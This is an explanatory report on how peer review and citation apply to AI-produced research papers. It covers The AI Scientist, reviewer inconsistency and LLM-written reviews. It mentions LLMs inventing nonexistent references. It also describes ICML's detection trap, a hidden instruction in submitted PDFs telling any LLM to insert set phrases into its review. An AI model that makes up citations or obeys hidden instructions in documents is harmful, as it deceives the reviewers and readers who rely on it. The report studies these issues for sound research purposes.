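# Peer review and citation as standards for judging AI-produced science

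## What do peer review and citation do, and what changes when AI writes the paper?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. In citation, they name the earlier work that a new paper draws on. These practices do much to determine which results a field treats as established and what jobs, grants and reputation researchers gain from producing them. Both practices developed around human authors. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and reason in language and code. Since about 2024, they have been able to produce complete research papers, and they can also write reviews. The change reached machine learning early because experiments in that field usually run entirely on computers.

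### One paper's way through a conference

In machine learning, the prestigious venues are annual conferences more than journals, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Suppose a group submits a paper to ICLR 2026. The authors leave their names off because review is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers don't learn each other's identities. The program chairs, who run the process, reject submissions that break the rules. This "desk rejection" decides only whether a paper gets reviewed.

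Reviewers then bid on the papers they want to read, and the organisers match papers to reviewers, which largely determines whether the reviewers know the subject. Reviewers had about three weeks to write their reviews. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide lists four questions for them to answer: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. Each reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection and gives reasons. The authors reply and may revise the paper, and reviewers may change their minds.

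Reviewers only give advice, and the decision starts with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews of each one and writes a "meta-review". NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement about how to synthesise reviews "largely determines our program". According to ICLR's guide for senior area chairs, they keep standards consistent across area chairs and settle borderline papers, taking the hardest to the program chairs.

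*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that the conference received 19,525 valid submissions and that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. The chairs desk-rejected 779 papers and accepted 5,355, while authors withdrew 5,042. The official acceptance rate of 27.4% is based on all submissions; excluding desk rejections and withdrawals, the rate was about 39%. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of many authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the chairs reset all scores to their values before the discussion and reassigned the area chairs.

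Publication puts an accepted paper on the record under its authors' names. (ICLR also makes rejected papers public, with names.) Citations come afterwards, if at all. Each later author, rather than a committee, decides whether the paper is worth citing.

### Filtering claims and handing out credit

In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, ICLR's chairs give four reasons to review papers rather than let anyone put up a poster. Review helps readers find good work in a literature too large for anyone to read, and it pushes authors to make their work more robust. It also gives research credibility with outsiders who cannot assess it, and helps institutions decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and computing power.

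That last purpose differs in kind from the others because it concerns the researcher, not the claim. Boudreau (2026) makes the same distinction in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, writing that peer review governs both the "certification of knowledge" and the allocation of resources. A single accept-or-reject decision therefore both filters claims and gives researchers credit.

A paper's usefulness to readers can differ from the credit it earns its authors. A careful repeat of an old experiment may be very useful to anyone deciding what to believe and still earn its authors little. A striking result may win someone a job years before anybody finds the mistake in it. Filtering makes sense whether a person or an AI wrote the paper, since readers want to know whether the claim holds, but credit needs a recipient who can use it.

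Filtering involves two judgements, which the ICLR chairs call correctness and significance. To judge correctness, reviewers check whether the main claims come with convincing evidence. The chairs regard correctness as mostly objective, though checking it "can require a huge amount of work". Significance depends on whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which the chairs consider entirely subjective, a matter of a community's shared taste.

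The philosophers Heesen and Bright, in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, argue for abolishing review before publication. They judge the change by its consequences for knowledge, paying particular attention to scientists' incentives, and find the effects positive or neutral wherever present evidence allows a reasonably confident answer. Both jobs would then have to be done after publication, and would depend more on citation.

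### Citation as pointer and as payment

In his 1988 essay *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton set out what a citation does. He argued that a finding becomes securely a scientist's own only when the scientist gives it away by publishing it for anyone to use. In return, the scientist receives recognition. Merton had proposed in 1957 that science rewards researchers with recognition from qualified peers, and in the later essay he ranks the forms this takes. The highest is an era named after one person, as in "Newtonian", followed by the Nobel Prize, then laws and constants named after their discoverers, then medals and named chairs. The lowest and by far the most common is having other researchers use one's work and acknowledge it. In his account, salary, promotion and access to equipment all follow from recognition.

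Merton gives citation two functions. The "instrumental" function is to direct readers to the source, so that they can assess the claim or find more on the subject. The "symbolic" function is to record whose idea it was. Each reference is a "pellet of peer recognition", and a researcher's reputation builds up from many of them. Merton holds that a reference gives this recognition even when the citing author expressly rejects the claim, so a citation shows that someone noticed the claim but doesn't show that it is true.

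Henry Oldenburg, who edited the *Transactions* of the Royal Society in the seventeenth century, persuaded habitually secretive researchers to disclose their work openly by guaranteeing them credit for it. That exchange explains why scientists care so much about being first, and why failing to cite a source one has used counts as theft. Merton also notes that an extreme emphasis on originality can lead people to falsify evidence, hoard data or leave out their predecessors. Recognition also goes most easily to those who already have it, which is the "Matthew effect" of his title. He cites a study of American physicists by Stephen Cole, which found that among papers of roughly equal quality, judged by their later citations, those by better-known authors were cited sooner. Economists and philosophers have since modelled formally how such rewards steer the choice of research problems.

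LLMs have produced references that lead to no evidence and credit nobody. Many ICLR 2026 submissions cited documents that did not exist or got the bibliographic details badly wrong. To find these references, ICLR's chairs ran software that checked references against bibliographic databases and web search results, but it raised many false alarms, for instance over foreign titles that authors had translated into English. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before the chairs rejected the confirmed cases.

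### How The AI Scientist makes a paper

An AI-produced paper is one whose research and writing were done mostly by an AI system, with or without human direction. A paper that contains an invented reference but is otherwise a person's own work doesn't qualify. The system is usually a research agent, an LLM with tools and permission to carry out many research steps on its own. The best-documented early example is The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners including the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes two versions of it. One modifies code that people supply, and the other, which is more independent, starts with no code.

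First, a user names a broad topic, and an LLM writes proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, with a problem, a new method and an expected outcome. While the LLM writes, the system searches academic databases such as Semantic Scholar and drops ideas that look too much like published work. This novelty check depends on what the search returns and how well the model interprets it.

Experiments take up the largest part of the design. The system first gets a basic prototype running, then tunes its settings, then carries out the main study, and finally runs "ablations", which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. Within each stage, it explores a tree of attempts. For each attempt, an LLM writes a plan and code, and the computer runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may try to repair it later. If the code runs,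 a second model that can read images inspects the plots, and the attempt is also marked as buggy if a label is unclear or a chart is misleading. An LLM picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next stage. Some branches repeat an experiment with different random starting values so that the paper can report averages and spread.

To write the paper, the system fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and plots. It runs up to twenty rounds of literature search to find works to cite and writes a short justification for including each candidate. The image-reading model checks that captions fit their figures.

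In the last step, the Automated Reviewer, another LLM, reads the finished paper and writes five separate reviews with scores, following NeurIPS's guidelines. It then acts as area chair and merges them into one decision. Lu and colleagues report that these decisions match real conference decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other, though that comparison needs a closer look. The whole run, from topic to finished paper, takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

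LLMs decide whether an idea is new, which experiment to keep, and whether the paper is good. No person has to approve anything until the paper is submitted.

### The workshop test

To see how human reviewers would judge such work, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the consent of the organisers and an ethics board. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with lower standards for acceptance. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collected negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The three papers were among 43 under review. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

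One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand, to avoid setting a precedent for publishing such work before the field had agreed on rules.

People did a fair amount of selection before any paper was submitted. In their earlier report on the same test, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) say that they picked three of about forty ideas the system proposed, ran the full process several times for each, and submitted the best manuscript. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. The team compares this to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to send out, and says it wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through review, not how often it would.

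The workshop's bar for acceptance was low. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three ordinary submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted about 97% of the time. One acceptance in three is, if anything, slightly below the workshop's average, but three papers are far too few to estimate an acceptance rate reliably.

The successful paper tested whether a neural network copes better with new combinations of familiar parts if training penalises large jumps in its internal representations from one step to the next. The penalty did not help, and the reviewers liked the clear account of a failure. When Yamada and colleagues checked the code, they found that roughly 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could seriously undermine the results. Neither of the two reviews they reprint mentions this. They also warned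 that the paper's wording could mislead readers about which part of the network the penalty acted on, and the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 had made that mistake. The second reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence rating that allows for having missed central parts of the paper.

The team judged that this paper deserved its place at the workshop but that none of the three was fit for the main conference. It listed naive ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failings. The models were from early 2025, even older than those Lu and colleagues describe in *Nature*, so these failings are weak evidence of what a research agent can do at the end of 2026. Lu and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer's scores rose steadily with the release date of the model doing the research. The point about reviewers is more likely to still apply. Three people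 read and passed a four-page paper whose most serious problem was found only when someone looked at the code.

### Cheap papers, costly checks

A research agent can produce a paper overnight with no human work beyond choosing a topic. The effort needed to check a paper has not fallen as much. ICLR 2026 needed about four reviews per submission, so a person who submitted the output of a hundred runs would need about four hundred reviews.

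Finished prose and tidy figures were also once a sign that a paper's authors knew the field, because producing them took some familiarity with it. They are now a much weaker sign. ICLR's chairs write of "paper-shaped objects", which AI systems can generate even for users who do not know the related work and cannot verify the main claims. The chairs note that much of the growth in submissions came before AI tools were good enough to matter, and that established researchers also feel pressure to produce more. But about 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, so they took up reviews while their authors supplied none. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these papers, and those that went to full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers with a committee member among the authors, though some were excellent. For 2027 the conference limits each author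 to twenty papers, and a group made up entirely of newcomers to one.

Peer review relies on authors to do most of the checking before they submit, which they do partly because their reputations are at stake. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) bars agents and LLMs from authorship because it defines an author as whoever takes responsibility for the work. If an author plagiarises, the organisers may reject all of that author's papers under consideration, pass the author's name to other conferences and inform their home institution. These penalties cannot affect The AI Scientist, which has no job or professional reputation to lose. They fall instead on the person who ran it, and can make that person more careful without giving them the expertise to spot a contaminated test set.

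## How are novelty, rigour and reproducibility turned into scores?

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2026 gives each paper six scores. Four rate its quality, clarity, significance and originality, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). The fifth is an overall score from 1 to 6, and the sixth is the reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5. NeurIPS provides no formula for calculating the overall score from the four ratings, so two reviewers who agree on all four can still recommend different outcomes.

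NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) use "quality" to mean rigour, which some venues call soundness. Reviewers judge whether the work is technically sound and complete, whether analysis or experiments support its claims, and whether the authors are honest about its weaknesses. Originality covers new tasks and methods, but also new combinations of known techniques and new insights from testing existing methods.

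Authors pick one of five contribution types, which changes what the ratings mean. A theory paper loses no marks for having no experiments, while a negative result has to contradict something people believed. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate a non-linear boundary, which would be rigorous, clear and important but not original, because readers would already expect the result.

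The main form has no separate score for reproducibility. Reviewers consider it under clarity, since a very well-written paper lets an expert reproduce the results, and in the overall score, where inadequate reproducibility is one reason for a 2. ACL Rolling Review, a system shared by the main computational linguistics conferences, does have a separate reproducibility rating. Its reviewers score soundness, excitement, reproducibility and the paper overall, each from 1 to 5 in half-point steps (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026, *Review Arcade*).

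In 2021 the overall NeurIPS score ran from 1 to 10 and was partly relative. A 6 meant "marginally above the acceptance threshold" and a 10 meant the top 5% of accepted papers, so reviewers had to guess where the conference would set the threshold. The 2026 levels describe the paper instead. A 5 is a technically solid paper with high potential value for at least one area of AI. A 4 and a 3 are also technically solid, but for a 3 the reasons to reject outweigh the reasons to accept. Reviewers also rate their confidence, and a reviewer can give a high score with a confidence of 3 or lower, which means they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details.

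### A five-point scale for novelty

"Good" and "excellent" say little about what makes a paper original. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, use a more explicit rubric in RINoBench, a benchmark that tests how well LLMs judge the novelty of research ideas:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every aspect already exists in earlier work |
| 2 | A minor variation on existing work |
| 3 | The aspects exist, but the idea may combine them in new ways, apply them in a new context or update them incrementally |
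| 4 | Introduces aspects that existing work lacks |
| 5 | Absent from existing work, and might open new research directions |

The benchmark's human scores come from 6,410 submissions to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately. Schopf and Färber dropped every paper on which any of these ratings differed by more than one point, which left 3,535. They averaged the ratings for each remaining paper and sorted the averages into five bins. An LLM then condensed each paper into a short statement of its idea, and further quality checks cut the set to 1,381.

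Under this procedure, the score definitions were written after the reviews, so no reviewer used them to choose a score. The first filter also removed the 45% of papers on which people disagreed most about novelty. Even on the easier papers that remained, the LLMs' scores differed considerably from the human ones.

The reader must also decide whether an aspect of the idea "already exists", which is the hardest part of applying the rubric. The answer depends on which earlier papers they know and how finely they divide the idea into aspects. A new combination of known methods gets a 3 on this rubric but could earn the top originality rating under the NeurIPS guidelines.

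### Novelty from a list of references

Researchers have tried to measure novelty statistically, without asking anyone's opinion. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, treated a paper's reference list as a record of the ideas it combines, and looked for unusual pairings in 17.9 million papers.

Researchers have scored novelty by taking every pair of references in a paper's bibliography (300 pairs for a paper with 25 references) and replacing each reference with the journal it appeared in. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred together across all papers published that year. To estimate how often the pair would occur by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the citation links between papers, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. The z-score of a journal pair is the actual count minus the average count in the shuffled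 networks, divided by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts. A positive score means the pairing is conventional, and a negative score means it is atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper then gets two numbers. The median z-score of its pairs shows how conventional most of its references are. The 10th percentile shows how unusual its strangest pairs are, and Uzzi and colleagues count a paper as novel if this second number is below zero. About 41% of papers in the 1980s and 1990s qualified.

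Papers with both a highly conventional median and some atypical pairings were the most likely to become "hits", which Uzzi and colleagues defined as papers in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The hit rate was 9.11% for these papers, 5.82% for highly conventional papers without atypical pairings, 5.33% for papers with atypical pairings but a less conventional median, and 2.05% for papers with neither.

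Anyone can compute this measure on the day a paper appears, but it reflects only which journals the paper cites, not how it uses them. Schopf and Färber point out that such methods cannot detect a paraphrased or conceptually equivalent idea. A paper that restates an old result in new vocabulary and cites two distant fields would look novel. This is more worrying for AI-produced papers, because a research agent can assemble the reference list by searching a database after the experiments are over, as The AI Scientist does, so the list may not reflect where the idea came from.

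### The disruption index

Uzzi's method looks backwards from a paper to its sources. The disruption index looks forwards, at whether later authors who cite a paper still bother to cite its sources. According to Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Funk and Owen-Smith devised it in 2017 for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. The formula is:

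D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper being scored but none of its references, n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D runs from −1 to 1. A high value is supposed to mean that the paper displaced earlier work, and a negative value that it consolidated that work.

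Suppose six later papers cite only a given paper, two cite it along with its sources, and twelve cite only its sources (n_k = 12). Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 12) = 4/20 = 0.2, which is mildly disruptive. If the paper had instead cited one very famous work, raising n_k to 392, D would drop to 4/400 = 0.01, even though people used the paper itself in the same way. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) note in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that n_k dominates the index in this way and pushes it towards zero.

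Leibel and Bornmann describe a worse problem, which is that n_k is meant to lower a paper's disruption score but does so only when the numerator is positive. If two papers cited only our paper and six cited both it and its sources, D would be −4/20 = −0.2. Raising n_k from 12 to 392 would increase D to −0.01, making the paper look less consolidating.

A paper can also score well with very few citations. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) give the example of a paper cited by three others, two of which cite none of its references. It scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, higher than in the example above. They also examined the data behind a recent study in *Science* and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, 57.5% and 56%, against 26.9% for China. One explanation they offer is that the index picks up authors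 citing local work instead of internationally shared references.

Some variants work better. *Synergy, not size* (2025) describes one in which a later paper counts towards n_j only if it cites at least a chosen number of the original paper's references. Leibel and Bornmann report that the index agrees better with other evidence of disruptiveness when that threshold is five. Every variant still depends on citations, which can take years to accumulate, so the index can't be used to decide whether to accept a paper or to judge much of what AI systems have written so far.

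### Rerunning the code and repeating the experiment

Reproducibility covers two checks. The first is rerunning a paper's code on its original data, which shows whether the paper reports what the code produces. The second is repeating the experiment with new code or new data, which shows whether the finding holds outside the original set-up. The workshop paper from The AI Scientist could pass the first check even though its test data overlapped heavily with its training data, because rerunning the code would reproduce the same contaminated numbers.

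Checklists are the easiest approach. Every NeurIPS submission includes one, on which authors state, for example, whether they supply code and data, specify their training settings and report error bars. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. Authors can have good reasons to answer "no". The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 did so on data sharing in the checklist for their own report on peer review, because the data identified people. Reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material or run the code.

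The conference is stricter in its track for datasets and evaluation methods. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) requires authors whose main contribution is reusable software to supply working code when they submit. Authors who withhold code for an analytical paper must justify doing so, and reviewers decide whether they can assess the claims without it.

Badges record that someone other than the authors checked some of the work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computing society and publisher, has separate badges for making code and data publicly available and for having them pass an inspection. It also awards "Results Reproduced" when other people obtain the main results using the authors' materials, and "Results Replicated" when they do so without them.

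Benchmarks now test research agents in a similar way. In CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers released in 2024, an agent receives the code and data from a published paper, gets the code to run and answers questions about the output. The best agent at release solved 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 95%, after people corrected errors in the automatic grading. PaperBench, from OpenAI, is closer to repeating the experiment, because the agent must write the code from scratch after reading the paper. Its rubrics divide 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 items, which an LLM grades one by one. The best agent scored 21% in April 2025, but that score is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. Reproducing a result also doesn't show whether it was new or worthwhile.

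### From scores to decisions

Area chairs can overrule reviewers' scores but mostly follow them. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026), an independent researcher, fitted a simple statistical model to 28,476 ICLR papers, using only the year and the mean and spread of each paper's scores. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the model ranks the accepted one higher about 93% of the time. In the model, an extra point on the mean multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 29, while a wider spread lowers them slightly. So most of the luck in the outcome comes from which reviewers a paper gets.

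NeurIPS has twice measured this luck directly. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups and had both groups independently judge the same 10% or so of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold. They gave each selected paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, split them at random into two committees, and told neither committee about the other.

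| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accept | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances the other committee rejects | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The random rate is how often two committees would disagree if each accepted papers by lottery. If each accepts a share p, they disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the papers, or 35.1% when p is 22.7%. Real committees disagreed less often than that, but about half the accepted papers would have been different with other reviewers. The 2021 figure includes 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

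Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the acceptance threshold. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the split decisions, the chairs said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. A stricter conference would not be more reliable, though. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for the most prominent presentation slots and agreed on only three.

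Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to individual scores. They modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or leniency, shared quality and personal opinion each accounted for about half of the remaining variation.

Reviewers also notice different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, broke the 2021 reviews into separate claims and found that the other committee had raised only 34.3% of them. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a much larger pool would eventually find. An LLM checked the concrete criticisms against the papers and judged that the papers plainly refuted 18.2% of them. This figure is probably somewhat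 too high, because the LLM read the final versions, in which authors may have fixed the problems.

Huang estimates that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of ICLR papers in each year from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend. The method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figures may be higher.

### The limit on agreement with people

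Researchers usually test an automated reviewer by comparing its scores or decisions with those of human reviewers, but noise in human judgment limits how closely the two can agree. Suppose a committee's average score is the paper's standing among all qualified reviewers plus independent noise. The correlation between two committees' scores then equals the share of the variation that comes from standing, which was 0.586 in 2021. Even a judge who knew every paper's standing perfectly would correlate with either committee at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.586.

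The ceiling is lower when a judge is compared with individual reviewers. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.312 between the scores of people who reviewed the same ACL Rolling Review paper, so by the same reasoning a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of about 0.56 with a single reviewer's.

Raw agreement can also mislead for accept-or-reject decisions, because committees reject most papers. In the 2021 experiment, the second committee agreed with the first on 77.0% of papers, while a program that rejected everything would have agreed with a committee on 77.3%. Some studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. A program that rejects everything scores 50% on this measure.

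An automated reviewer that matched human opinion perfectly would still repeat the errors that people share. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so agree completely while judging badly. An automated reviewer would also have lost marks if it had found the contaminated test set in The AI Scientist's workshop paper and rejected the paper, because the three human reviewers had passed it.

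## Who reviews AI-produced papers today?

An AI-produced paper usually goes through the same review as any other paper. Very few venues have a separate process for these papers, and reviewers often can't tell whether a person or a research agent did the work. Reviewers are short of time, and many now use an LLM for part of the review.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Submissions to the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year. Its organisers responded by nearly tripling the committee to over 28,000 people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, put submissions to the 2027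 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) at 60,000, three times the previous year's number. ICLR's chairs note that expert review needs many experts, and that people early in their careers may not yet recognise common mistakes in experimental design.

In late 2025, some researchers grew suspicious of the ICLR 2026 reviews they had received, which seemed oddly long and asked for non-standard statistics. One of them, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference for AI-written text, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). Pangram, which sells detection software, screened all 75,800 reviews. Emi's *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that the company classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement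 in more than half.

To check for false positives, Pangram ran its software on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and it classified none as fully AI-written. At Pangram's general error rate for human text, 1 in 10,000, about eight of the 15,899 flagged reviews would be mistakes. But these checks cover only text written without AI help. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors that often labelled reviews as AI-written when an LLM had only polished a person's writing. Some of the 21% may therefore be reviewers' own opinions, reworded by an LLM.

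### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The organisers of AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The review period ran from August to November 2025. The AI review included no score or recommendation and did not replace a human reviewer. Authors whose papers passed the first phase could reply to it, and the senior committee members who made the decisions could read it.

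The system converted each PDF into plain text and examined the paper in five passes, covering its story (how it frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test the mathematics and search the web for related work. An LLM merged the findings into a draft review, checked it for unsupported claims, and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' identities, and a person inspected what it found. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

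The organisers then asked authors and committee members to rate their agreement with statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The gap was widest for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and for raising points nobody had considered (0.61). Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (0.38), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

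People chose whether to answer, and they rated their impressions of the reviews, so the ratings don't show whether the criticisms were right. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the human reviews came with ratings that could get their papers rejected and the AI reviews did not. That can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

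Among committee members, who had less at stake, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate test. They had an LLM plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference, ran the system on the altered papers, and had another LLM check whether each review identified the flaw. The system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. Its significance pass had caught 53%, so the final review left out some flaws the system had already found.

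### ICML's ban, and the reviewers who broke it

By contrast, ICML tried to keep LLMs out of reviewing for part of its 2026 conference. One of its two rules for reviewers banned LLMs altogether. The other let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. For 29.4% of main-track papers, authors insisted on the ban. About half of the reviewers ICML asked were willing to work under either rule, so ICML could assign some of them to a rule at random.

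Kim and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they moved a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted limited LLM use to the rule banning LLM use. ICML accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers' confidence was almost the same. The second experiment compared reviewers of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer randomly assigned to each rule. The average difference between their scores was 0.002 points. Reviews under the limited-use rule were about 5.5–7% longer. In the first experiment, area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher in quality, but about half of that difference disappeared after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length.

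The experiments measure the effect of a rule that many reviewers ignored, so they do not show that LLMs make no difference to reviewing. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the limited-use rule admitted to at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The true shares may be higher, because ICML excluded known violators from the survey. Pangram's software classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% among those assigned to limited use.

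The 95% confidence interval for the 0.002-point difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071, but the size of the effect the experiment could have missed depends on how many reviews the ban changed. If it changed how people wrote only 13 in every 100 reviews, as Pangram's figures suggest, a rough calculation shows that LLM use could still shift a score by about half a point in either direction without being detected. The survey suggests a much larger change, since 91.5% of reviewers under the limited-use rule reported using an LLM, and the undetected effect could then be no more than about a tenth of a point.

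Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful LLM use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. About 41% of reviewers under the limited-use rule had an LLM check technical correctness, which the rule neither allowed nor forbade. Area chairs, whose synthesis of the reviews carries much weight, had no specific guidance. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 75 had used an LLM for their duties, most often to polish their writing or synthesize the reviewers' views.

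*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's chairs looked for reviewers who broke the ban. The chairs put an instruction invisible to human readers in each PDF, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. Software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use both by chance. The chairs estimated the probability of one or more false accusations across the conference at 1 in 10,000, and a person also checked every match.

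The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who had to review because they had submitted papers. The chairs rejected the 497 papers linked to these 398 reviewers, including papers with co-authors who had broken no rule. The chairs said they were punishing a broken promise and were not judging the quality of the reviews.

The 506 reviewers caught by the trap were about 5% of those under the ban, far fewer than the 22.5% who admitted to breaking it. The trap mainly catches reviewers who upload the PDF and paste the AI's output into the review form. It is also public now, and several survey respondents called it obsolete.

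### AI authors and AI reviewers at Agents4Science

The organisers of Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. They argue in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* that almost all journals and conferences forbid naming an AI as an author, and that this gives researchers a reason to hide how much AI did. Authors therefore had to declare how much of the work AI had done at each stage.

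The Agents4Science conference received 315 submissions, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and passed the other 253 to three LLM reviewers, which scored them from 1 to 6 under NeurIPS's 2025 guidelines. Each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

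All three LLMs had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned to match human scores on past ICLR papers. Their scores still differed widely:

| LLM reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average paper would have cleared the 4.0 threshold if Gemini had been the only reviewer, but would have fallen far short if GPT-5 had been. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. These models are more than a year old, so the exact scores matter less than how much the reviewers' standards differed under the same rubric.

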